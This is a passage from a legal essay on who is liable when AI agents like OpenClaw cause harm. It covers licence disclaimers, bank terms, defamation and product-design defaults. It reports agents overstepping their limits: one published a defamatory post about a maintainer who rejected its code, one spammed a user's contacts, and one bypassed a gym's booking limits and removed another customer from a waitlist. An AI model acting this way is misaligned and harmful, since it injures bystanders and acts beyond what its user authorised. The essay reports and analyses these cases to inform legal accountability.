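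The law also limits exclusions of liability for deliberate or extreme misconduct. New York's highest court held in *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992) that a fire alarm company could not rely on an exclusion if it had been grossly negligent. California's Civil Code forbids contracts that excuse a party from liability for fraud or wilful injury, and the state's supreme court has also refused to enforce a release of liability for gross negligence. Apache's exception therefore often preserves liability that the developer could not have excluded anyway. To overcome the MIT exclusion on this ground, the woman would need evidence that the developer knew of repeated accidental deletions, had a simple fix and did nothing. American product liability law separately limits the use of disclaimers against injury claims.

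### British and German limits

British law applies different statutes to consumers and businesses, and the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 now mostly protects people who are not consumers. Under the Act, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and an exclusion for other negligent losses must be reasonable. The Act covers notices as well as contract terms, so a developer cannot avoid it by arguing that the licence is not a contract. But it applies only to liability that arises in the course of a business. Steinberger might have escaped it while OpenClaw was a hobby project, but the sponsored foundation might find that harder.

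If the woman lived in Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which covers dealings between traders and consumers, would help her considerably. The hosting company could not exclude its duty to provide the service with reasonable care and skill. Section 46 also gives consumers a remedy if digital content supplied under a contract damages their device or other digital content and reasonable care would have prevented the damage. The remedy can apply to free content, but only if there is a contract with a trader, so the uncertainty about whether the MIT licence is a contract matters here too.

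Both British statutes also weaken the standard reply to a novice, that she knew the risk and accepted it. Where a term or notice tries to exclude liability for negligence, a person's agreement to it or knowledge of it does not by itself prove that they voluntarily accepted the risk. A recorded "yes" in a setup wizard is therefore not enough on its own to prove that the user did so.

German law is stricter about the exclusion clause, though more lenient toward someone who gives software away. Nobody can exclude liability in advance for harm they cause intentionally. In standard terms offered to consumers, a party also cannot exclude liability for gross negligence, or for physical injury caused by ordinary negligence. The exclusion in the MIT licence makes no exception for any of these. German courts generally strike out an overbroad standard clause instead of narrowing it to what the law allows,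 so the developer could lose the whole exclusion.

The developer's liability would then depend on ordinary law. Under section 521 of the German Civil Code, someone who makes a gift is liable only for intent and gross negligence. In 1984 the Federal Court of Justice applied that standard to a company that had given away potato pulp as cattle feed, after the animals became ill. If a German court treats free software as a gift, the developer's liability would be roughly the same as under section 8 of the Apache licence. The hosting company charged for its service, so section 521 does not protect it. The EU's product liability rules separately ban contractual exclusions of the liability they impose.

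### What courts have not decided

The well-known court cases on open-source licences concern copying and distribution. No equally well-known case settles whether an open-source disclaimer bars a claim by an ordinary user whose files the software destroyed.

In *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), a company that said it had lost access to a large amount of bitcoin sued the developers of several networks to make them help recover it. Some of the software carried the MIT licence. England's Court of Appeal let the claim proceed because the developers arguably owed duties to owners, but the case ended without a trial. It shows that an MIT licence does not always end a case at the outset, but it gives little support to a user of an agent tool, because the alleged duty concerned control over other people's assets rather than careless design.

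### The refund request to OpenClaw's creator

In March 2026 a user asked Steinberger to refund the cost of tokens, the units model providers charge by. Claw Times, a site that covers OpenClaw, retells the story from a Business Insider report. The user had spent more than eight hours setting up the agent to work on confidential board documents. The agent's output contained wrong figures, made-up data and contradictions, which the user spent hours more correcting.

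Steinberger posted the request on X and offered a full refund for OpenClaw, which was free. "I felt generous," he wrote. "Rounded up to zero." When a commenter objected that many jurisdictions provide remedies for damage, Steinberger pointed to the licence.

This was a sound answer to a request for a refund. OpenClaw was free, and the money for tokens normally goes to the model provider. The complaint was also about poor quality, which is what "as is" covers. The user also lost time, a form of pure economic loss that is hard to recover in negligence even without a disclaimer.

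But the commenter also had a point, because damages compensate for harm, which can far exceed the price that a refund returns. Mitchell notes that the law does not assume that people who receive software for free give up their right to sue. If the agent had destroyed the only copy of the board documents, an answer based on the price would have missed the issue. It would have mattered much more what the licence said, whether the user had agreed to it, which country's law applied and how careless the developer had been. Steinberger was probably right about this claim, but it would not be safe to rely on the same reply for another.

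### The terms of paid services

Paid services can get customers' agreement by making them accept terms when they open an account. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents from nine providers of AI coding tools. The providers generally gave users the rights to the tools' output and made users responsible for checking it.

The terms differ most in who pays for losses. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater. They define "Actions" to include operating software, so they were clearly written with agents in mind. Replit, an online programming service, requires users to cover any loss it suffers from their use of the platform. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, asks for a narrower indemnity that covers unauthorised use, legal violations and content users submit.

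If the hosting company in the invented case had copied Anthropic's liability cap, the woman could recover at most $100 or her fees toward her $8,000 loss. If its terms included an indemnity like Replit's and the shop sued it for $40,000, the company could then demand that money from her. A private customer would have strong grounds to challenge an indemnity of that size as unfair or unconscionable, particularly if the company had advertised to beginners.

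OpenAI promises business customers that it will cover certain claims over the model's output, unless the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. Protection therefore depends on what the customer did, which is easier to prove than whether the customer was an expert. A developer of agent tools could do something similar by accepting some liability for users who keep the approval prompts on.

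Treude argues that these documents treat whatever an agent does as an extension of the user's intent. This made sense when a programmer reviewed each suggestion, but makes less sense when an agent takes many steps alone. The study covers coding tools, whose users are mostly programmers. The same terms are harder to defend for a service aimed at people who cannot check the agent's work.

### Banks' terms on losses caused by agents

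An agent that can pay bills also brings the user's bank into the dispute. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let just any outside agent into customer accounts (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). In November, Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) described tighter account access rules that might make customers liable for their agents' mistakes. Qué!'s *JPMorgan, Citibank y Bank of America avisan* (2026) added PNC and Citizens to the list. Wells Fargo's new section on outside agents took effect on 24 November and makes customers responsible for what their agents do, including their mistakes, according to Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*.

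The banks' documents contain several different rules. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use* require an indemnity from anyone who accesses account data through its systems: "You manifest your assent to this indemnity by accessing account data". The examples are data breaches, so the clause appears to be aimed at companies that collect customers' data. It is poor evidence that a private customer must pay for an agent's mistaken transfer. The bank has a separate agreement for its digital platforms, with sections on login credentials and limits on liability. A customer in a dispute should obtain the version of the account agreement that was in force on the day of the payment.

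Federal law limits what these terms can do. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E limit a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers, and the Act does not let consumers waive those rights. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warned in January that banks might unintentionally bear the risk of agents' mistakes. What counts as unauthorised is disputed. A transfer generally does not count if the customer gave a card or login to the person who misused it, unless the customer had told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. CBA, a trade association for retail banks, argues that the consumer may therefore be liable when an agent is involved.

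That argument treats the agent like a friend who borrowed the customer's bank card. The comparison can be challenged because software is not a legal person, but a court could reach the same result by treating the agent's payment as the customer's own act. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that by 8 December, California was examining whether the banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

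## Separate the user's own losses from harm to other people

The shop in the invented case accepted no terms, so its $40,000 claim is separate from the woman's $8,000 claim, even though the same agent caused both losses.

### How far the user's acceptance reaches

If the woman sues over her files, the developer and the hosting company can argue assumption of risk. Under this defence, a person who knowingly and voluntarily accepts a danger cannot sue over it. Many American states now use it to reduce compensation instead of barring the claim.

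The defence depends on what the claimant knew and accepted, so the woman's click does not affect the shop's claim. A parachutist who signs a release may lose her own claim against the parachuting school. If the school's carelessness causes her to crash through a greenhouse roof, the greenhouse owner can still sue. Yao applies the same limit to agents. A user's informed choice to let an agent work unsupervised may count against that user's own claim, but it does not excuse defamatory statements about someone else.

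The shop could still use the notice as evidence against the woman, to show that she had read about the danger and ran the tool anyway. It could also use the notice against the developer, who can hardly deny foreseeing harm by novices after telling them not to run the program.

An American rule called negligent entrustment could strengthen the second use. Under section 390 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who supplies an object to a person likely to use it dangerously because of "youth, inexperience, or otherwise" can be liable to the people that person hurts. The usual example is lending a car to an unfit driver. The rule covers only physical harm, so the shop would be asking a court to extend it. The rule would fit the hosting company, which dealt with the woman directly, better than a developer who published code for anyone to download.

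### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library. In February 2026 he rejected a code contribution from crabby-rathbun, an account run by an OpenClaw agent. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about his "prejudice" (Willison, 2026).

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, in a statement Shambaugh published in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about the work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. After the agent reported negative feedback, the operator told it only to "act more professional", and left it running for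 six days after the attack.

Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the piece without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an AI. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account then became inactive.

The obvious claim is defamation. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, told Lawfare that libel means false statements of fact that damage a reputation. He added that a private person who can prove a loss might need to show only that the defendant was careless. The accusation of prejudice is a weak basis because a court could treat it as opinion. The "obvious factual hallucinations" that Shambaugh also found in the post would be a better basis.

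It would be fairly easy to argue that the operator was careless, because telling an agent to blog often and not to ask questions invites it to publish things nobody has checked. Leaving the post up weakened the operator's position further, since American law can hold people liable for knowingly failing to remove defamatory material from property they control. The operator's best defense would be that Shambaugh was a public figure in this dispute. Shambaugh would then have to prove that the operator knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility, which is hard to prove about someone who had not read them.

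Shambaugh could also sue the developer, then Steinberger. OpenClaw's default personality file instructed agents to "have opinions" and let them rewrite the file. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Volokh has suggested that negligent design of an AI program could support a libel claim. Courts have had few chances to consider such ideas. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, June 2026) counted only nine American libel suits over AI output.

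Proving the loss might be the hardest part. The Volokh Conspiracy contrasts a job applicant rejected because of a false AI statement with a person who cannot tell who saw the statement. The applicant seems to have a strong claim. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, which is some evidence of damage. But he also wrote "I can handle a blog post" in his first post, which a defence lawyer would quote.

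### The messages, the gym class and the dating profile

The other three incidents did less damage to reputations, and it is less clear that the people affected could recover anything.

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account in early 2026. The agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). Steinberger responded that the project was for "tech savvy people that know what they are doing". Boyd fit that description and later wrote his own security patches for the tool.

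The contacts could sue Boyd, but courts rarely award compensation for annoyance alone. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California rejected Intel's claim over mass emails because they had not damaged or impaired its computers. A federal statute lets recipients claim $500 for each unlawful text from an automatic dialler, but since *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) it has covered only equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. An agent texting someone's contacts does not need one.

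The Australian gym booking involved a clearer wrong but an even smaller loss. The user, "Andrew", first asked his OpenClaw agent to book classes, and it got around the gym's limits to book months ahead. He then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent removed the person in first place, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. When Andrew asked it to put that person back, it could not (Information Age, *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*). Many Reddit users doubted the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, but Australia's cyber security agency treated it as a real warning in a statement (ASD, 2026).

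The displaced customer could sue Andrew for negligence. His second request looks more careless than his first, because by then the agent had exceeded the booking limits. The customer might also have a contract claim against the gym, whose booking software let one user cancel another's reservation. But a place on a waiting list has almost no monetary value. The gym or its software supplier might have a larger claim for the cost of investigating and fixing the flaw, though Andrew would reply that the flaw was theirs.

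The agent behind the dating profile may not have malfunctioned. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026) describes MoltMatch, a site where agents looked for partners on people's behalf. One of its most popular profiles, "June Wu", used photographs of June Chong, a Malaysian model who had no agent and had not consented. Andy Chun, a professor in Hong Kong, thought a human had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with her pictures.

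If he is right, Chong's main claim is against that person. She could also sue Nectar AI, the company behind the site, particularly if it ignored a request to remove the profile. Many American states let people object to commercial use of their image, and as a model she could show that people pay to use hers. Compensation for her distress would depend more on which country's privacy law applied. A claim against the developer of the agent tool is weaker when a user sets out to deceive. *Operational Agency* (2026) accepts that a malicious prompt can become the legal cause of the harm, but argues that a developer who carelessly made the tool easy to exploit may still share the blame.

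Jack Luo, a computer science student, had told his agent to join Moltbook, a social network for agents, and other platforms. It made him a dating profile on MoltMatch that he felt did not represent him. Luo was the user, so any terms he had accepted and any warning he had ignored would count against him, but not against Chong.

An expert-only notice would not have prevented the harm in these four incidents, even if everyone had obeyed it. Boyd, Andrew and Luo all worked or studied in technology, and Shambaugh's operator knew enough to isolate the agent on a virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's data but not Shambaugh. The four cases do not prove that experts are more dangerous, because early users of OpenClaw were disproportionately technical. None of the incidents is known to have led to a lawsuit.

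### The user's duty to supervise

A bystander who sues a user for negligence has to show that the user could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), this is the main obstacle because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt, but it should become easier to overcome as the risks become better known.

Official advice can speed up that change. In August 2026, ASD told individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and review and approve their actions, especially where they might affect other people. A court could use this advice to judge what a careful person would have done. It could use an expert-only notice in the same way, but only if the notice describes the relevant danger. A warning about hackers does little to show that a user should have expected her agent to damage a shop's booking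 system by mistake.

The shop must also show that it suffered a kind of loss for which it can recover. If the agent corrupted the shop's software or records, the shop can argue that this was property damage and caused its lost sales. American courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose. If the agent only filled every appointment with false bookings, the shop's loss looks purely economic, and a negligence claim might fail no matter how careless the woman was. The shop should therefore find out what the agent did to its system before choosing a defendant.

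### The comparison with an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. If the agent counted as the woman's employee, the shop would not have to prove that she supervised the agent badly.

Under the usual test, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), what matters is control over how the work is done as well as over the result. Users of agents typically choose the result and leave the method to the software, so Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose customer is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. If the agent abandons the task altogether, he compares it to an employee on a "frolic", a personal outing for which the employer is not responsible. In both cases he would place more of the liability on the developer or the company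 that deployed the agent.

The contractor comparison is incomplete because someone injured by a human contractor can sue the contractor, and someone injured by an employee on a frolic can sue the employee, but nobody can sue software. In The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*, the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney said, "Only a legal person can be liable at law". Excusing the user therefore leaves the bystander with nobody to sue unless the developer or distributor is liable on some other ground. Their liability is far from certain for a free tool, where strict liability is doubtful.

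*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) calls vicarious liability "an awkward fit" for AI because an organisation may lack the necessary control. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the contrary argument from incentives, that a company should not escape liability by giving software a job it would otherwise have given to an employee. This is persuasive for businesses, but less so for a woman organising her files at home, who would not have hired anyone to do it.

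Courts may be able to avoid the comparison. *Agentic AI*, by the Australian law firm Mallesons, notes that AI agents are neither employees nor agents in the legal sense, but advises organisations to assume they will be liable anyway. It cites a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's attempt to disown its chatbot's misleading statements. The tribunal did not need to treat the chatbot as staff, because it found that the airline itself had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy. A bystander can make the same kind of argument against a user who supervised an agent badly.

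### Defendants who are anonymous or cannot pay

A notice that makes users responsible does not stop a bystander from suing the developer. But the notice can help the developer persuade a judge or jury that the user was the careless one. If that works, the bystander may have to collect most of the damages from a user who cannot be found or has no money.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign blame when they cannot blame the software. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, one of which involved an agent deleting business data. About 36 percent of the participants who passed the attention checks assigned some fault to the AI itself. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again.

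In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, participants moved some of its share to the user or the victim instead of giving it all to the company that deployed the system. This was partly because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the user or victim in 26 of 95 answers. The experiment did not test expert-only notices, but using such a notice to blame users in advance could plausibly strengthen the tendency.

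Users can be hard to identify. The operator of the agent in Shambaugh's case remained anonymous even after coming forward, and used models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. In the United States, a claimant can sue an unnamed person and ask a court to order a platform to reveal account details, but courts often first require evidence that the claim has merit, and the details may be false. Shambaugh has called for rules on operator liability and a way to trace agents to their owners.

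*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a more radical solution, the "A-corp", a limited-liability company through which a person would run an agent. The law might eventually require one for every capable agent. An injured bystander would then have a named defendant to sue, but limited liability normally protects the owner's personal assets. The proposal relies on existing exceptions to that protection for many cases in which a human could have prevented the harm.

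A user who can be found may still be unable to pay. Home insurance sometimes covers careless damage to other people's property, but it often excludes purely financial losses such as the shop's lost sales. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) mentions unjust enrichment, under which a court can make a company give up profits it gained unfairly at others' expense, but a developer who gives the tool away may have no such profits to surrender. Another problem is how to divide an insolvent defendant's share of the loss.

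### The case for suing the user

There is a good argument that the person who runs an agent is the natural defendant. That person chose the task, granted the access, benefited from the result and could have switched the agent off. The developer of a free tool may know none of this. California already bars defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defence, whether they built the AI or only used it.

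Legal experts disagree about how much of the burden AI companies should carry instead. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo of the University of Washington doubts that American courts would impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, victims would have to prove negligence. Anat Lior of Drexel University argues that the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies that host or deploy the models.

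The argument for suing the user is strongest against someone like Shambaugh's operator, who understood the technology, gave the agent wide freedom and let it continue after complaints. It is weaker against the woman in the invented case, who had no earlier sign of trouble and paid a company to set the tool up because she could not do it herself.

Inexperience is not normally an excuse. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, and the shop could argue that a novice running an agent should be treated the same way. But Lord Denning's reasoning relied partly on drivers having to carry insurance, which meant the learner would not have to pay personally. People who run agents at home have no duty to insure, so the same standard could ruin them financially without compensating the victim.

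Holding the woman liable might not prevent much harm either. *How to Count AIs* argues that liability deters nothing if the person could not practicably have prevented the damage. Approval prompts could have helped her only if she had known that they existed and which actions to refuse. Her other option was not to run the tool at all, as the notice advised, and that is the developer's best argument against her. But the hosting company gave her the opposite advice when it sold to her, and it is also easier to find and more likely to be insured. The shop should therefore name the company as a defendant alongside her.

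## Check the design as well as the warning

A bystander who sues the developer or the hosting company needs a legal claim that does not depend on an agreement. American product liability law may provide one, because even a clear warning does not excuse a needlessly dangerous design. Before a court compares designs, the bystander has to show that the agent tool is a product, that the defendant is the kind of seller the law covers, and that the loss is more than financial.

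### Software as a product

Section 402A of the older Restatement does not define "product", and its examples are physical things such as cars and water heaters. The American Law Institute has replaced that section with its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, but each state decides which version to follow. Section 19 of the newer text covers tangible goods, plus things such as electricity when people distribute and use them in much the same way.

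In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida applied product liability law to an AI app. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to chatbots on Character.AI, took his own life. The company argued that the app was a service, not a product. Courts do not usually treat ideas or expression as products, so the judge separated the app's words from its features. The judge held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in those features, such as its alleged failure to confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content.

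She relied partly on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida court treated a ride-hailing app as a product. A Lyft driver had hit the claimant, who blamed the app for distracting the driver. Much like the shop in the invented case, the claimant was harmed through software that someone else was using.

The reasoning in *Garcia* fits agent tools better than it fits chatbots. The woman in the invented case complains about deleted files, not about anything the agent told her, and deleting a file is plainly a function. A claimant would certainly quote OpenClaw's documentation of May 2026, which describes the tool as "both a product and an experiment", though that phrase does not settle the legal question. The developer could reply that published source code is more like a book of instructions, and courts rarely impose strict liability for the information in a book. That comparison is weak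 when the user installs the program with one command and never reads the code.

The judge also let Garcia sue Google as a component maker, because she alleged that Google had substantially participated in building its models into the app. It would be harder to sue a model provider on this theory if it sells the same access to every developer.

*Garcia* is still weak authority. The judge ruled on a motion to dismiss, so she assumed the alleged facts were true, and her decision does not bind other courts. Character.AI has since settled, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Goldman thought early wins like this one might be "false hope" for claimants (*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

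Courts have split over whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a California state court found Facebook more like a service, while a federal court in the same state allowed product liability claims over particular features of several platforms. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing among other things that ChatGPT is not a product.

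### Giving code away

Strict product liability applies to people "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products", even if they charge nothing. Under section 20 of the newer Restatement, a company is a commercial distributor if it hands out free samples to promote its goods or gives a product away to promote some other business. But a supermarket that lends shoppers trolleys as a convenience is not a distributor of trolleys.

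On this test, Steinberger was probably not a commercial distributor when he released a hobby project in November 2025. The OpenClaw Foundation's position is less clear. A claimant could argue that a free agent promotes the paid models and chips of the foundation's sponsors, which include OpenAI and NVIDIA. The foundation would answer that it sells neither. American courts have not settled how section 20 applies to sponsored open-source software.

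The hosting company is an easier target because it charges its customers. It would argue that it sells a service rather than a product, and courts often decide mixed cases by asking which predominates. The host takes a considerable risk if it puts its own name on the agent and never mentions the developer, because under section 14 a company that sells someone else's product as its own is liable as if it had made it.

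Some states protect ordinary resellers from strict liability. Minnesota, for instance, releases a seller from such a claim if the manufacturer is solvent and the claimant can sue it there. The protection does not cover a seller that had significant control over the design, so a hosting company that chose the agent's settings might not be protected.

If neither defendant counts as a commercial seller, the claimant can still sue for negligent design. That claim involves much the same comparison of designs, but the claimant must also show that the defendant was careless.

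### When lost money is the only damage

The rule against recovering pure economic loss bars some of these claims, but not all. Section 21 of the newer Restatement allows compensation for damage to property other than the defective product, and for financial losses caused by that damage.

In *Lloyd F. Smith Co. v. Den-Tal-Ez* (1992), an electrical fault in a dentist's chair started a fire. The Minnesota Supreme Court allowed tort claims for the property damage, including claims by other tenants of the building who had never bought the chair. In *Minnesota Mining v. Nishika* (1997), the same court refused to let companies recover lost profits under a warranty when they had neither bought nor used the goods and had suffered no property damage.

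The woman's files are separate from the agent, so her $8,000 claim resembles the tenants' claims if the court accepts data as property. The shop's $40,000 claim resembles the tenants' claims only if the agent damaged the shop's records or software. Otherwise the shop is more like the companies in *Nishika* and will probably lose.

### Design and warning defects under section 2

Under section 2(b) of the newer Restatement, a claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design and show that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". A court or jury may consider how likely and serious the harm was, what the alternative would have cost, how it would have affected the product's usefulness and consumers' range of choice, and what the marketing led people to expect. The alternative must not create other dangers just as great. Most states require proof of an alternative design in such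 cases, though courts in a few mainly consider whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

Section 2(c) applies the same formula to missing or inadequate warnings. Jotwell calls that test less clear and supports a proposal to require claimants to show a "reasonable alternative warning". Even without that requirement, a careful claimant would draft one. For the invented case, it might read, "This agent can permanently delete your files by mistake, without asking you first."

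The woman's warning claim may fail on causation if she clicked past the notice without reading it. Under Florida law, as the *Garcia* judge summarised it, a user who did not read a warning cannot win by arguing that it was inadequate, because a better one would have gone unread too. Her design claim avoids this problem, because a safer default protects even people who read nothing. The shop could argue that a better warning would have changed what the hosting company did, but it would also do better to focus on the design.

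### Why a warning is no longer enough

Under comment j to section 402A of the older Restatement, a seller who gives a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded", so a product that is safe when the user follows the warning is not defective. The newer Restatement rejects this approach. Comment l to section 2 generally requires a safer design where one is reasonable, even if the seller gives a warning, because warnings may not reach users, and users may be inattentive or lack the motivation to comply.

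In the Texas Supreme Court case *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a 16-inch tyre had a clear warning label, with an instruction never to mount it on a 16.5-inch rim and a picture of a worker thrown into the air by an explosion. Roberto Martinez mistook a 16.5-inch rim for a 16-inch one, and the tyre exploded when he mounted it. His expert testified that a stronger steel bead, the part that holds the tyre to the rim, would have prevented the injury. Competitors had been using such beads for years.

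The court upheld the award of compensation by five votes to four and declined to follow comment j. The label still counted as evidence that the tyre was reasonably safe, but the jury could weigh it against the safer design. One of the manufacturer's engineers had agreed at trial that people may miss a warning but always encounter the design. Similarly, when a hosting company's script skips an agent tool's setup warning, users don't see the warning but still encounter the tool's design.

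An expert-only notice might fail even under comment j. The label on the tyre gave a mechanic instructions for using it safely. A notice warning novices not to use a tool doesn't make it safe for the remaining users, and an experienced programmer can also lose files when an agent misreads an instruction. The developer would have a stronger case under comment j if the notice also included instructions to keep backups and turn on the sandbox, and if those steps prevented the harm.

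Justice Abrams's opinion in *Uloth v. City Tank Corp* (1978), from the highest court of Massachusetts, is an even closer parallel because the injured man was a novice. Leslie Uloth, a general labourer, was filling in for a sick colleague on a rubbish truck. Nobody had given him instructions about the compacting blade. Ten minutes into the job, he started the blade, thought the truck was about to leave and jumped onto the rear step. He lost his balance, and the blade severed his foot.

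The jury found that the manufacturers had been careless in designing the truck but not in warning about its dangers. The manufacturers appealed, arguing that the truck had worked as intended, that the danger was obvious and that an adequate warning should be enough. The court rejected all three as absolute defences, though a jury could still consider them. It held that a designer cannot rely on a warning alone if "a slight change in design" would prevent serious injury. Uloth's witnesses had described several such changes, including a control that stopped the blade when the worker let go and a cycle that paused partway. Other manufacturers already used some of them.

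OpenClaw defends unprompted commands as a deliberate choice, which is a version of the argument that the truck worked as intended. That may be a good reason to close a security report, but under the reasoning in *Uloth* it would not defeat a design claim.

The analogy has limits, since Uloth lost a foot and the woman lost files. The court also stressed that a worker may have to use a dangerous machine or leave the job, but the woman chose to install an agent at home. The trial judge had ruled against Uloth on strict liability, so he won on negligence instead.

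### What a disclaimer cannot exclude

Section 18 of the newer Restatement prevents sellers of new products from using disclaimers, waivers or similar terms to defeat a valid product claim for harm to persons, because most consumers lack the information and bargaining power to protect themselves. The section leaves open what happens when well-informed consumers with real bargaining power accept less protection in return for something else.

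Suppose an agent that controls a home's heating switches it off by mistake in winter, and an elderly resident develops hypothermia. If the agent is a product and its developer is a commercial distributor, the exclusion in the MIT licence would not bar the resident's product claim, even if she had accepted the licence herself.

The woman cannot rely on section 18 for her files, because it does not cover property damage or lost money. A term excluding those losses can be effective if the parties fairly bargained for it. She would have to argue that she never agreed to the term or that it was unconscionable.

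### Testing the agent's default settings

A claimant has to identify a specific alternative design and show that it was feasible when the developer released the version that caused the harm. This is easier than usual with OpenClaw, because by May 2026 the tool already included many of the safer settings as options. Its documentation also advised users to "start with the smallest access that still works", although the default settings let the tool run commands without approval.

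Courts have disagreed about how far offering an optional safety feature protects the seller. The law firm Severson summarises a case in which a worker fell from a scissor lift after failing to fasten a chain across the entrance. The manufacturer also sold a version with a self-closing gate, and the jury was entitled to find that leaving the gate off was a defect. But in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), New York's highest court held that a bus without an optional reversing alarm was not defective, because the buyer knew the product well, knew about the alarm and could judge whether it was needed. This reasoning gives the seller a good defence if a programmer turned off a safeguard, but a poor one if the user was a novice who never knew it existed.

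Claimants will also want to cite later improvements, such as the access levels in version 2.0. In *Martinez*, the jury heard that the manufacturer had adopted the stronger bead in other tyres a year after making the one that exploded. Federal courts generally exclude evidence of changes made after an accident when it is offered to prove a defect, but they may admit it to show that a safer design was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

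#### Commands without approval

In the safer design, the agent asks the user before running a command, or runs only listed commands without asking. OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation described both options. If a claim concerns a version from November 2025, the claimant could point to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which already asked users before running many commands.

Approval prompts are a substantial burden on skilled users. A job that should run overnight stops at the first prompt, and someone who sees fifty prompts a day may start approving them without reading them. Asking only before actions that are hard to reverse would reduce both problems, though software cannot always identify those actions. According to OpenClaw's documentation, its approvals do not account for every way one program can load another.

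The woman would also have to prove that a prompt would have saved her files. If the prompt had shown her a line of code, she might well have approved it without understanding it. A plain question such as "Permanently delete 340 files?" would have given her a real chance to stop the agent.

#### No sandbox

A default sandbox would have kept the agent away from most of the computer. OpenClaw had a sandbox by January 2026, when its setup warning recommended it to beginners. The May documentation also describes a milder alternative, which limits the agent's file tools to a single folder. That setting helps only if the agent cannot get around it by running commands.

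A default sandbox would be a small inconvenience to experts, who could turn it off in the settings. It might cause novices more trouble. The sandbox in the May documentation uses Docker, a separate program for running software in isolation, which many home computers do not have. An isolated agent also cannot tidy a real documents folder until someone gives it access, which brings back part of the danger. The developer could fairly argue that a default sandbox would have made the tool useless to the woman. The hosting company has less of an excuse, because it could have set up the isolation for her.

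#### Unrestricted deletion

The third default is permanent deletion. An agent could instead move files to a recycle bin, or save a copy of the folder before starting work. Neither idea was new in 2025, since home computers had offered recoverable deletion for decades. A bin built into the agent's file tool would miss files that the agent deletes by running a command, but a saved copy would protect against both kinds of deletion.

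This uses some extra disk space but otherwise hardly affects skilled users. People who need to erase confidential documents could have a separate command. The hardened configuration in OpenClaw's documentation also prevents deletion, but by blocking the file tools altogether, which rules out much of the useful work too.

Recoverable deletion is therefore the woman's best alternative design. It would probably have avoided most of the $8,000 cost without interrupting the agent or requiring her to understand a command. It is also the hardest of the three designs for the developer to dismiss as an obstacle to experts.

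These safeguards don't help the shop much, because a recycle bin on the woman's computer cannot restore someone else's booking system, and a sandboxed agent may still have internet access. The shop should argue for a different safeguard, such as requiring approval before the agent changes anything on a system that its user does not own. This would be harder to build, because the agent would first have to identify who owns the system.

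### Full access as the tool's purpose

The developer's main reply is that an agent without broad access is a different and worse product. People install OpenClaw because it can act on their own files and accounts while they do something else. This argument has some legal support. The Texas Supreme Court accepted that a manufacturer does not have to destroy a product's usefulness to make it safe, and the legal scholar Ausness lists personal autonomy and consumer choice among the interests that may sometimes outweigh safety.

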